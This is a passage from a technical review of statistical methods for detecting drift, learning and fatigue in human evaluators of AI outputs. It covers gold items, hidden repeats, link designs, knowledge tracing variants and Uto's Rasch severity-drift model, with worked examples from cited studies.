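The two criteria conflict, however, because the pairs with the most certain answers also tend to be the easiest. An evaluator may score 98% on them throughout while getting worse at close calls. Interviewees in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) likewise warned that unrepresentative gold labels systematically miss problems. A set meant to detect change should therefore include some harder items whose answers experts have settled. Confidence scores from a reward model also reflect the preferences of the people who trained it, so an evaluator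 whose taste has moved away from theirs would appear to have become less accurate.

Paying a bonus for passing a gold test also complicates the measurement, because evaluators may work only as carefully as the test requires. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n gold items, whereas with fixed effort it would shrink exponentially. A flat gold score could also hide learning, because an evaluator who has improved can pass with less effort.

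### Hidden repeats

A hidden repeat is an item that the same evaluator judges again without being told it is a repeat. It measures consistency, even when the right answer isn't known. It can't show accuracy, since an evaluator may make the same mistake twice.

Few researchers collect repeat judgements. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report them, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics, and note that there is no agreed interval between the first judgement and the repeat.

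*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) used repeated items specifically to look for drift. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers, mainly as annoying or legitimate. They worked in two batches on different days, and each researcher saw the items in their own random order. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers, making 80 repeats per person.

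The first annotator gave the same label as before on 61 of the 80 repeats, and the second on 67. Three of the first annotator's labels changed to "annoying" and four changed from it. For the second, two changed to "annoying" and none from it. The researchers used McNemar's test to check whether the changes went in one direction more often than chance would predict. The p-values were 1 and 0.5, so there was no sign of drift.

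This is weak evidence of stability. The exact test needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% level, and the second annotator had only two. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for papers from 2026 also rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, while staying flat within each. Repeats within a batch cannot detect a jump between batches. The first annotator's rate hardly moved, which suggests the second batch was not more annoying in general, but the two rarely agreed on which uses were annoying. Repeating some first-batch items in the second batch would have tested the jump directly.

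It also matters which items are repeated. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored a subset of texts a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's new scores correlated with their own old ones. The subset deliberately included texts on which they had first disagreed strongly, so their agreement was likely to rise even if they had not learned a common standard. Choosing the repeats at random avoids this problem.

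Rare verdicts need many more repeat judgements. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) had experts tag 90 descriptions twice, using 24 types of error. Many types were too rare for consistency to be assessed. Among the more common ones in Italian, consistency ranged from 0.19 to 0.66, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

Evaluators may also remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Giving repeated items new identifiers and leaving a long gap before they reappear can help. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) also reversed the order of the two answers in each repeated pair, and ratings still changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. Even without memory, consistency on repeated items may be an upper bound on overall consistency. *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a study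 of stock phrases that recur in medieval Latin documents, notes that stability is easiest on repeated material.

### Linking evaluators and weeks

Comparing severity across evaluators or weeks requires shared items, called link items. Each evaluator can judge only some of the items, as long as a chain of link items connects all the evaluators. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, the first of 99 raters judged music samples 1 to 4, the second judged 3 to 6, and so on until the last rater's samples overlapped with the first's.

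To show change, the chain must also connect periods. In the assignment below, each letter is a block of 50 items.

| Evaluator | Week 1 | Week 2: new items | Week 2: link items | Week 2: hidden repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A, B | D, E | 10 from C | 10 from A |
| Ben | B, C | E, F | 10 from A | 10 from B |
| Chloe | C, A | F, D | 10 from B | 10 from C |

Ana and Ben share block B in week 1, so a model can compare their severity then. In week 2, Ana judges ten items from block C, and Ben's and Chloe's earlier verdicts help to estimate the quality of those items. If she approves fewer of them than expected from her week-1 severity, she has become stricter. She has never seen these items before, so memory cannot affect her verdicts. Without the last two columns, the two weeks would have no items in common, and a model could not detect a shift shared by all three evaluators. The design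 adds 20 judgements for every 100 new ones.

Ten link items are too few to estimate one evaluator's severity precisely. On the Rasch model's log-odds scale, an estimate from n yes-or-no verdicts has a standard error of at least 2/√n, which it reaches when approval and rejection are equally likely on every item. The fall in the English mammogram readers' false alarms is a shift of 0.3 on this scale. Detecting a shift of that size in one evaluator with 80% power would take about 350 link verdicts in the second week, even if the quality of every item and the evaluator's earlier severity were known exactly.

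*Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* (Uto, 2020) used simulations to estimate how many tasks and raters two exams must share to link their scores accurately. The model has the same form as the approval formula, with a candidate's ability in place of an output's quality. When every rater scored everything, two common tasks and one common rater were usually enough. With 100 candidates and two of ten raters scoring each answer, the exams needed about six common tasks and raters in total. With 1,000 candidates and 20 raters, they needed 10 to 12. Even a few common tasks require many verdicts, because every candidate answers each one.

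Uto also simulated changes in about half of the common raters and tasks between exams, and one or two more were then needed. But the simulated changes in severity were small, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a third of the shift in the English readers. The method fixes common raters at their old severity, which assumes that they have not drifted. To measure drift, at least some of the links must therefore be items whose quality stays the same.

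### Gold items that give themselves away

Airports have long planted gold items. Their software projects images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of real luggage and records how many the security officers catch. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to rate 600 such images. They judged that 34% contained a visible artifact or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, and that 14% looked artificial overall. They found one of these faults in 65% of the images with a threat projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those with bags.

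Declines in judgement are harder to detect when evaluators can recognise gold items. If an evaluator recognises a third of them and always gets those right, a fall in accuracy from 85% to 75% on ordinary items appears as a fall from 90% to 83% on gold items. Detecting this smaller fall takes about 400 gold items per period instead of 250. If the evaluator gradually learns to recognise more gold items, the gold score rises, which can be mistaken for an improvement in judgement.

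Even gold items that evaluators can't recognise can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Airports plant threats partly because screeners become more lenient when real threats are rare. If 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, but gold items make up 10% of the queue and half of them are harmful, then almost 6% of the actions the evaluator sees are harmful. That may keep the evaluator stricter than they would be without gold items. Immediate feedback on gold items also trains the evaluator. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines whether planted targets need such feedback to improve detection.

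### When there is no agreed right answer

Some tasks, such as choosing the better of two stories, have no gold answers, and scoring evaluators against one expert's taste would count legitimate differences as errors. A team can still build items whose correct answer is known from how they were made. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* includes pairs of identical responses, which an attentive evaluator should rate as identical. A team can also damage a good answer, for instance by removing a necessary step or inserting a false figure, and check whether evaluators prefer the original. Both kinds of item can reveal a loss of attention, but they provide little information about finer judgements of quality.

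Hidden repeats cover those finer judgements. If an evaluator disagrees with others in the same way on repeats, the cause is probably a stable difference in taste, while verdicts that flip at random suggest noise. Verdicts that mostly move in one direction suggest drift, although the evaluator may have come to understand the task better.

Agreement with colleagues is the easiest substitute for gold answers, but also the riskiest. Harvey et al. warn that people can agree because they misread the same instruction in the same way. Agreement also stays high when everyone drifts together, and a steady evaluator whose colleagues have changed will look like the one who drifted. Older verdicts on link items provide a fixed point for comparison, so a project without gold answers needs more link items than one with them.

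## Fitting knowledge tracing to evaluators who learn

A log of gold items, which have known answers, shows which judgements an evaluator got right and in what order. Tutoring software keeps the same kind of record for students, and education researchers have based knowledge tracing on it since the 1990s. Their models suit evaluators who learn, but are less suited to evaluators who tire. They also need a steady supply of gold items, which most oversight work lacks.

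### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Corbett and Anderson introduced the standard version, Bayesian knowledge tracing. It treats each skill separately and assumes that a learner either has the skill or lacks it. Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, sets out its four parameters:

- initial mastery, L₀: the probability that the learner has the skill before the first item
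- learning, T: the probability that a learner who lacks the skill acquires it on any one item
- slip, S: the probability that a learner who has the skill answers wrongly
- guess, G: the probability that a learner who lacks the skill answers correctly

If L is the current probability of mastery, the predicted accuracy on the next item is

P(correct) = L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G

Once the answer is in, Bayes' rule revises L:

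after a correct answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]
after a wrong answer: L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The learner may also have learned something from the item, so a second step adds that chance:

L_next = L′ + (1 − L′)T

For a two-way judgement with L₀ = 0.3, T = 0.1, S = 0.1 and G = 0.5, predicted accuracy on the first item is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. If the evaluator gets it right, L′ is 0.27/0.62 = 0.44. The learning step raises this to 0.49, and predicted accuracy on the second item is 0.70. If the evaluator gets the first item wrong, L′ is 0.03/0.38 = 0.08. The learning step raises this to 0.17, and predicted accuracy on the second item is 0.57.

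Three correct answers in a row raise the estimated probability of mastery to 0.81. A mistake on the fourth item lowers it to 0.51, about where it was after the first. A mistake changes the estimate more than a correct answer does because half of all guesses succeed. A correct answer multiplies the odds of mastery by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, while a wrong one multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimate passes 0.95 only after six correct answers in a row.

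### From students to evaluators

When knowledge tracing is applied to evaluators, the skills are spotting different kinds of fault, the answers are judgements of gold items, and the teaching is feedback or practice alone. Each kind of fault needs its own four parameters, because someone may be good at spotting arithmetic errors and bad at spotting fabricated citations. Initial mastery is the share of new evaluators who can already spot that kind of fault, and slip is the share of items that a capable evaluator gets wrong through inattention.

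The guess parameter needs the most care. A value of 0.5 is right on average if half the gold items are flawed, but few people guess evenly. Suppose evaluators who can't spot the fault approve 80% of all outputs. They are right on 80% of the sound outputs and 20% of the flawed ones, so a model with a single guess rate would overestimate their skill after a run of correct approvals. Fitting separate guess and slip rates for sound and flawed gold items avoids this.

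A team can also make guessing harder by requiring evaluators to mark where the fault is as well as reject the output. A guess might then succeed only 5% of the time, and one correct answer would raise estimated mastery from 0.3 to 0.89 before the learning step, compared with 0.44 in the example above. This may be the easiest improvement available to a team with few gold items.

If T is zero, the model is static: no evaluator ever changes, and each either can spot the fault or guesses. Knowledge tracing is therefore justified only if the model predicts answers better with T above zero than with T at zero.

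### Where the fit is poor

Most items have no known answer, so evaluators' judgements on them can't be used directly to update the mastery estimate L. Colleagues' votes can serve as a provisional answer key, but errors in the key weaken the evidence. If the key is right 80% of the time, agreeing with it multiplies the odds of mastery by about 1.5, compared with 1.8 for an error-free key, and disagreeing roughly halves them instead of dividing them by five. These figures assume that the key's errors are unrelated to the evaluator's own, which is false when everybody misses the same subtle fault.

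Most evaluators also get no feedback. Students in tutoring software usually find out at once whether they were right, and T describes what they learn from that feedback. When Milička and colleagues withheld feedback, people did not get significantly better at recognising AI text, which suggests a T near zero. The model also has no state for the participants who kept choosing the wrong text, because its lowest state is guessing. With the parameters above, even an endless run of mistakes leaves mastery at 0.125 and predicted accuracy at 55%, because the model treats every item as another chance to learn.

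A third difficulty is that an AI answer can contain several faults, and an evaluator may reject it for the wrong reason. The standard model allows only one skill per item, so a correct rejection would count as evidence that the evaluator can spot a particular fault, even if they never noticed it. Gold items with one planted fault make it possible to measure each skill separately, but they look less like ordinary work.

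Knowledge tracing fails when evaluators judge taste rather than fact, because there is no right answer to learn. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that preference labels range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to answers that reflect no preference. An evaluator whose choices become more consistent over a week may have formed a preference without becoming more accurate. A hidden state can still be useful if it represents something other than skill. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each answer's score depends on the evaluator's current state, such as stress from distressing material. They offer it as a hypothesis to test and have not fitted it to data.

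### Why the standard model cannot represent fatigue

Standard knowledge tracing assumes that evaluators never lose a skill. The estimate L can fall after a mistake, but only because the mistake makes it less likely that the evaluator already had the skill. If an analyst estimates mastery at each item from all the answers, including later ones, the estimates can never fall from one item to the next.

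Suppose an evaluator gets the first 20 gold items right and then only half of the next 20. The model can explain this only by assuming that the evaluator had the skill throughout and was unlucky later, or lacked it throughout and was lucky earlier. If many people show this pattern, the best fit is close to universal mastery with a slip rate of 0.25. This describes a steady evaluator who is right 75% of the time, the same result a static reliability model would give.

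Van de Sande's formula for the average learner shows the same limit. After n items, average accuracy is

1 − S − A(1 − T)ⁿ, where A = (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀)

The curve rises when A is positive and can fall only if A is negative, which requires S + G to exceed 1. A correct answer then lowers the estimate of mastery, so the parameters no longer have their intended meaning. An unconstrained fit of the average curve to data from tiring evaluators may well produce such values, which are a sign that the model is wrong for the data.

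One remedy is to add a forgetting probability, F. Khajah, in *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery*, calls the rule against forgetting too restrictive for real data and cites earlier work in which dropping it improved predictions for students. The second step of the update becomes

L_next = L′(1 − F) + (1 − L′)T

With T = 0.1 and F = 0.05, average mastery settles at T/(T + F) = 0.67 and average accuracy at 77%. Accuracy falls towards that level from 90% in a group that starts with full mastery, and rises towards it from 62% in a group that starts with mastery of 0.3. However, the average can't rise and then fall, and it doesn't respond to rest, because the model counts items, not hours. An evaluator who has "forgotten" the skill on Friday afternoon still lacks it on Monday morning, so the model describes a lasting loss rather than fatigue, which recovers.

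Letting the slip rate depend on time on task comes closer:

log-odds(S) = s₀ + s₁ × (time since the last break)

If the odds of a slip triple over an hour, a skilled evaluator goes from 90% accuracy to 75% and returns to 90% after a break, with mastery unchanged. A mistake at the end of the hour then divides the odds of mastery by two instead of five, which is fairer because tired people make mistakes even when they have the skill. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a teaching module on these methods, describes a precedent from tutoring in which the slip rate varies with the situation, for instance because very quick answers are more often slips. The next section covers a separate family of models in which accuracy itself can fall gradually.

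### Different parameters, the same curve

In the formula for the average learner, initial mastery and guessing enter only through A, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. All three rows below have T = 0.1, S = 0.1 and A = 0.28.

| Guess | Initial mastery | Average accuracy, item 1 | Average accuracy, item 10 | Average mastery, item 10 | Accuracy on item 2 after a correct item 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
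| 0.4 | 0.44 | 62% | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 62% | 79% | 73% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 62% | 79% | 64% | 66% |

These groups look the same on a plot of average accuracy, although nearly half of the first group could spot the fault from the start and hardly anybody in the third could. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, first pointed out the problem and argued that performance data alone could never resolve it. Van de Sande showed that it affects only the average curve. The order of each person's answers carries more information. As the last column shows, a first correct answer is a better sign that the second will be correct too when more people have the skill and fewer guess. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, likewise conclude that under mild conditions only one set of parameters matches the full pattern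 of answers.

This result assumes unlimited data, and fits to real data remain unstable. The differences in the last column are only about four points. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro (2024) warn in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles* that the usual fitting algorithm can still produce several viable sets of parameters.

Beck and Chang fitted knowledge tracing twice to data from 360 children learning to read 3,532 words, once with ordinary starting values and once with prior distributions that favoured plausible parameters. The two fits predicted new answers almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.614 and 0.620 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet the first fit implied that a child needs 22,313 encounters with the word "twist" to master it, and the second implied 15. Good predictions of an evaluator's next answer are therefore weak support for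 a claim about when that evaluator mastered the task.

Prior limits on the guess and slip rates help, but not all the limits used in education suit evaluators. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, Corbett and Anderson kept guess below 0.3 and slip below 0.1, later researchers kept both below 0.5, and Beck required only that their sum stay below 1. A two-way judgement with a guess rate of 0.5 satisfies only the last limit. Estimating the guess rate directly is better, for example from a few items that nobody could judge without the skill.

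Doroudi and Brunskill see a more serious problem when people learn in a way the model doesn't assume, because the best-fitting parameters can then contradict their own definitions. Evaluators may well learn in such a way, and their average accuracy may not reveal it. Knowledge tracing treats learning as all-or-nothing, yet with L₀ = 0.075, T = 0.048, S = 0.1 and G = 0.5 it gives an average curve that stays within two points of the gradual rise in Milička and colleagues' feedback group. If participants improved gradually, a typical one was about 65% accurate on the tenth pair, but if their learning was all-or-nothing, 41% were already 90% accurate and the rest were still guessing.

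### Counting past successes and failures

Performance factor analysis, which Pavlik, Cen and Koedinger proposed in 2009, drops the hidden state. It predicts the next answer from counts of past ones:

log-odds(correct) = sum over the item's skills of (β + γ × past successes + ρ × past failures)

Here β reflects how easy the skill is, and γ and ρ give the effect of each earlier success and failure. If β is 0.5, predicted accuracy starts at 62%. If each success then adds 0.10 to the log-odds and each failure adds 0.05, the log-odds after ten correct judgements and six wrong ones are 1.8, and predicted accuracy is 86%. The formula sums over skills, so it can handle an output with two kinds of fault, which the standard form of knowledge tracing can't.

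It has two drawbacks. First, it ignores the order of the answers, so ten correct judgements followed by six wrong ones give the same prediction as six wrong ones followed by ten correct. Khajah describes a related model, DASH, that counts successes and failures separately over the past hour, day, week and month, which would at least show a recent decline. Second, a positive γ doesn't prove that anybody learned, because the formula has no term for individual ability and able evaluators accumulate successes even if they never improve. Before interpreting γ as learning, an analyst should add an ability term for each person and check whether γ stays positive.

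### Choosing crowd workers by how fast they learn

Item response theory, the family that includes the Rasch model, already has an ability term. It can describe learning if ability grows with practice. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation*, used such a curve to pick crowd workers:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a ln(K + 1) − b)))

K is the number of practice items whose answers the worker has seen, a is the worker's learning rate and b is the difficulty of the task. With b = 0 and a = 0.55, accuracy rises from 50% before practice to 79% after 10 items, 84% after 20 and 87% after 30.

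The researchers recruited two groups of volunteers, one of 27 and one of 35, to answer yes-or-no questions about photographs. The first group had to recognise petunias and the second Lenten roses. Each person had already worked on three other image tasks, such as recognising elephants or planes. On the new task, everyone answered 30 practice items and 30 test items, in alternating batches of ten, and saw the correct answers after each practice batch.

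Sun and colleagues then compared ways of choosing the best seven people from the first group and the best nine from the second. In each round, their own method predicts each worker's accuracy from the earlier tasks and the practice answers so far, uses the learning curve to project accuracy after the next round, and drops the lower half of the pool. The table gives the chosen workers' average accuracy on test items.

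| How the method chooses workers | Petunias | Lenten roses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy after equal practice | 76.4% | 95.6% |
| Drop the lower half each round | 77.1% | 94.4% |
| Regression on earlier tasks | 77.1% | 93.6% |
| Drop the lower half, using earlier tasks | 78.1% | 95.0% |
| The same, plus the learning curve | 79.8% | 96.1% |
| Best possible choice | 91.4% | 100% |

The full method beat the three static baselines in the first rows by a relative 3.5% to 4.5% on petunias and 0.5% to 2.7% on Lenten roses. The learning curve alone accounts for 1.7 percentage points on petunias and 1.1 on Lenten roses. The researchers report no margins of error, and seven people with 30 test items each give at most 210 answers, so 1.7 points is no more than four answers. The method also gained on four simulated datasets, but this was to be expected because the simulated workers learned according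 to the method's own formula.

The curve also mixes learning with prior skill. When K is zero, it predicts the same accuracy for every worker, whatever their value of a, so it can only represent somebody who already knows petunias as a very fast learner. This does little harm when the aim is to choose good workers, but a high value of a shouldn't count as evidence that a person improved. Giving each worker a separate starting ability would fix this, but would add another parameter to estimate from 30 answers.

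Practice itself had a much larger effect. After one round of ten items with feedback, average accuracy across all workers rose from 55% to 79% on petunias and from 65% to 85% on Lenten roses. The researchers calculated that training becomes worthwhile once a worker does 2.3 real items for every practice item on the first task, or 3.3 on the second. For a team with few gold items, using some of them for feedback looks more valuable than modelling who learns fastest.

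### Neural networks that trace learners

Deep knowledge tracing replaces the explicit parameters with a recurrent neural network, which updates a summary of past answers after each item and uses it to predict the next answer. The network can in principle pick up patterns that nobody specified, including fatigue. But its summary is a long list of numbers with no individual meaning, so a predicted fall in accuracy comes without an explanation. Khajah cites follow-up studies which found that most of deep knowledge tracing's early advantage over Bayesian knowledge tracing came from differences in how researchers had scored the two models. Khajah's own extensions of Bayesian knowledge tracing, which add student ability and problem difficulty, came within 0.04 AUC of the best models on seven of eight student datasets.

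Deep knowledge tracing also needs a lot of data. Kondapaneni, Perona and Mac Aodha (2022) say in *Visual Knowledge Tracing* that the original method needs thousands of learners and tens of thousands of answers. Their version works with data from about 150 people per task, partly because it uses the images as well as the answers.

The researchers recruited 150 people for each of three tasks: telling apart five butterfly species, three classes of retinal scan (two diseased, one healthy) and three kinds of artificial object called Greebles. Each person classified 30 images with feedback and then 15 without. The researchers trained models on some of the learners and tested them on others, predicting which class a person would choose, whether right or wrong. Recurrent networks were better than a static model by about 8% on butterflies and 6% on retinal scans. On Greebles, where people learned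 least, the static model was better by about 3%. A model with a separate classifier for each time step did worst, because each classifier had only one answer per learner to train on.

These results suggest that tracing helps where people learn and overfits where they don't. But the comparison favours the recurrent networks in two ways. The static model used one classifier for everybody, so some of the networks' advantage may come from recognising who is good at the task rather than from tracking change over time. The networks also received the correct class of the image the person was about to judge, and their performance dropped sharply without it. The ordinary items an AI evaluator judges have no such label, so a similar model would work well only on gold items.

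The models differ widely in the data they need:

| Model | What the log must contain | Rough amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | Right and wrong answers in order, with one kind of fault per gold item | 25 people with 3 items per skill for a rough estimate of mastery; 250 people with 6 items for the parameters |
| Performance factor analysis | Counts of successes and failures, with every kind of fault in each item tagged | Three parameters per kind of fault, shared by all evaluators |
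| Learning curve with item response theory | Number of feedback items seen, accuracy per batch, ideally records from earlier tasks | Sun and colleagues used 27 and 35 people with 30 feedback items each |
| Visual knowledge tracing | The items themselves, their correct labels and each response | About 150 people with 45 items each |
| Deep knowledge tracing | Long sequences of answers, tagged by skill | Thousands of people, tens of thousands of answers |

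The figures in the first row come from a simulation study that *KT Learning Lab 1* summarises. The lower figure applies only when learning is slow and the estimated moment of mastery can acceptably be off by two or three items. All the studies behind the table involved either students or people classifying pictures.

### Nobody seems to have tested this on judges of AI outputs

No published study appears to fit knowledge tracing to people judging AI outputs. The nearest fitted models are static. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022), people who couldn't program helped choose between candidate programs by judging what the programs should output, and they were right 72% of the time. The model of their errors has one parameter for each person and one for each subject area, none of which depends on how many items a person has done. It predicted which answers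 were correct with an AUC of 0.68.

The largest set of field data shows no sign of learning. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, analysed 541,621 decisions by 483 bookkeepers who checked how an AI system had categorised transactions. They counted a correction as good if no other reviewer later overturned it. The share of corrections that survived stayed between 98.5% and 99.4% from the first week to beyond the sixteenth, and they conclude that a reviewer's quality is a stable trait.

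But their measure could easily miss learning. A survival rate of 98.6% in the first week leaves almost no room for improvement. The measure also leaves out AI errors that a reviewer wrongly confirmed, which matter most for oversight. Tenure also restarts with each client, so many of the "new" reviewers may have had years of practice. The result is good evidence that experienced professionals don't need months to settle in with a new client, but it doesn't show whether novices learn.

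Experiments provide tentative evidence, however, that evaluators do learn. In *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), people rated whether texts came from a human or a machine, and their average rating shifted early in the session before levelling off. The researchers interpret the shift as learning, but it could also reflect a change in how readily people suspect a machine, and average ratings of human and AI texts did not differ significantly. Milička and colleagues provide stronger evidence of learning, because accuracy rose in their feedback group.

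The easiest test would be to fit a static model, a gradual learning curve and Bayesian knowledge tracing to the same answers in their public data, and see which best predicts each person's next answer. Seventeen scored pairs per person may be too few to distinguish gradual from sudden learning, but they should be enough to show whether either learning model predicts better than the static one.

For judgements of quality, the smallest useful experiment would need about 100 evaluators and one kind of fault, such as a false figure in a summary. Each evaluator judges 40 gold items, half of them flawed, in a separate random order. A random half of the evaluators see the right answer after each of the first 30 items. Everyone judges the last ten the next day without feedback, so that only gains that last overnight count as learning. If feedback raises accuracy from 60% on the first ten items to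 75% on the last ten, while the other group stays at 60%, 50 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that individual gains have a standard deviation of 15 points.

The static model in this comparison should have an ability for each person and a difficulty for each item. Otherwise the learning model could predict better just because it captures differences in ability between people, as may have happened with the butterflies. Both models should also predict from the same earlier answers, because Saputra (2026) warns in *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History* that the ranking of such models can change with the history they receive. The researchers would fit both models to most of the evaluators, predict the others' answers one at a time, and repeat until they had held out everyone once.

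One evaluator's 40 answers are too few to choose between a learning model and a static one. If accuracy rises steadily by the amount above, those answers are only about a third more probable under a correct learning model than under a static model. Over 50 people, that advantage compounds to a factor of more than a million. If the learning model fits better only in the feedback group, evaluators are learning from the feedback, and T should be near zero for those who never receive it. If it fits better by the same margin in both groups, people probably needed time to get used to the task. If the static model fits the feedback group equally well, there is no reason to trace knowledge for that kind of fault.

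## Fitting models of changing strictness and accuracy

Knowledge tracing needs answers marked right or wrong, and its standard form allows skill to rise but not fall. Some other models estimate severity from ratings without an answer key, while others track accuracy as it rises or falls. Most of these models come from exam scoring and crowdsourcing, and nearly all assume that an evaluator changes little from one day to the next.

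### A separate severity for each period

The formula for approvals subtracts an evaluator's severity from the quality of the output. The many-facet Rasch model does the same for rating scales. When all the answers come from one task, it compares each score k with the score just below it:

log-odds(k rather than k − 1) = 1.7 × (quality − severity(r, t) − step(k))

Here r is the evaluator and t is a period, such as a session or a day. The value of step(k) is the quality at which an evaluator with severity 0 is equally likely to give k or k − 1. The factor 1.7 only sets the units. Suppose an essay has quality 1 and the step from 3 to 4 is at 0.5. An evaluator with severity 0 who is deciding between those two scores chooses 4 in 70% of cases. If their severity rises to 0.5, they choose 4 in 50% of cases.

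The static model has one severity per evaluator. Adding a daily change in severity shared by the whole group can capture everybody becoming stricter on Thursday, but not half the group becoming stricter while the other half becomes more lenient. Estimating a separate severity for each evaluator on each day can capture both. However, ten evaluators working for 20 days would then require 200 severities instead of ten, each estimated from a single day's scores. The model would also still need link items or separate random orders.

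### Letting one day inform the next

Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, reduces this cost by connecting the periods. Each evaluator's severity follows a random walk:

b(r, t) ~ N(b(r, t − 1), s(r))

The model draws severity in each period from a normal distribution centred on the previous period's severity, with standard deviation s(r). Suppose an evaluator's severity on Monday is known to be −0.2, and Tuesday's scores alone suggest +0.4 with a standard error of 0.3. If s(r) is 0.1, the model treats most of the jump as noise and the estimate for Tuesday is −0.14, but if s(r) is 0.6, it treats most of the jump as real and the estimate is +0.28.

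s(r) is therefore the typical change in an evaluator's severity from one period to the next. Because these random changes partly cancel, the total change typically grows only with the square root of the number of periods. An evaluator with an s(r) of 0.1 will typically be 0.2 away from their starting point after four periods and about 0.45 after 20.

The model estimates s(r) from the data, starting from a prior that the analyst has to choose. Uto uses a log-normal prior with median e^μ. The default, μ = −2, gives a median of 0.14. Uto recommends a lower μ if hardly any evaluators are likely to drift, and a μ between −1 and 0 (medians of 0.37 to 1) if strong drift is likely.

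The choice of prior matters most when data are sparse. In a simulation with 500 essays, ten evaluators and five periods, a μ of −5 flattened real changes when only two or three evaluators scored each essay, while a μ of 0 made steady evaluators look unstable. The estimates became more accurate as more evaluators scored each essay. An analyst with sparse data should therefore fit the model with at least two priors and be suspicious of any drift that appears under only one of them.

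Uto also used simulations to measure how much the time link helps. They covered 100 to 500 essays, five or ten evaluators, and three or five periods. About 60% of the evaluators were nearly steady and the rest drifted strongly. The table gives the average error (root mean square) on a scale where evaluators' starting severities have a standard deviation of 1.

| Who scores each essay | Error in severity, with time link | Without time link | Error in essay quality, with time link | Without time link |
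|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.165 | 0.244 | 0.322 | 0.329 |
| Three evaluators | 0.247 | 0.336 | 0.467 | 0.480 |
| Two evaluators | 0.277 | 0.401 | 0.552 | 0.569 |

The link reduces the error in severity by 26% to 32%, but the error in essay quality by only 2% to 3%. It is therefore much more useful for identifying evaluators who have drifted than for improving scores. The simulations favour the link, because Uto generated the data from the model that contains it. The alternative model gave each evaluator an unrelated severity in every period, so the comparison doesn't show whether a static model would have done just as well.

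Even with the link, small drifts are hard to detect. The English mammogram readers' log-odds of a false alarm fell by 0.3, or about 0.18 in Uto's units. The typical error in severity was 0.08 in the most favourable simulation, where each evaluator gave about 167 scores per period, and 0.43 in the least favourable, where each gave about four.

### Five evaluators told to misbehave

For a test with real data, Uto asked 134 Japanese university students to write an essay and ten people to score the essays from 1 to 5. Each of the ten scored about a quarter of the essays on each of four days, in their own random order. Five more people scored the same essays with instructions to be biased in particular ways. The table shows the estimates for four of these five and three of the original ten.

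| Evaluator | Instruction | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | s(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Become stricter each day | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 12 | Become more lenient each day | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| 13 | Alternate between lenient and strict | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 14 | Use mainly scores 2, 3 and 4 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
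| 4 | None | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 | 0.37 |
| 6 | None | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 9 | None | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 | 0.10 |

The model recovered all three patterns of drift that evaluators were instructed to follow. Evaluator 11's severity rose by 1.51 over the four days, which cut the odds of their giving a score rather than the one just below it by a factor of 13. Evaluator 14 used the scale in an unusual but consistent way, and the model correctly estimated almost no drift. It could do this because Uto gives each evaluator their own steps between scores.

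Because s(r) measures the size of the changes but not their direction, an analyst also needs to look at the daily estimates. Evaluator 13 has the highest s(r), despite ending only half a point from where they started. Evaluator 4, who had no instructions, has a higher s(r) than evaluator 12, who was deliberately drifting.

Low values of s(r) also need some caution. Eight of the ordinary evaluators, and the two whose instructions concerned only which scores to use, have an s(r) between 0.09 and 0.17, while the prior alone has a median of 0.14 and a mean of 0.22. Four days contain only three steps, so these estimates depend heavily on the prior.

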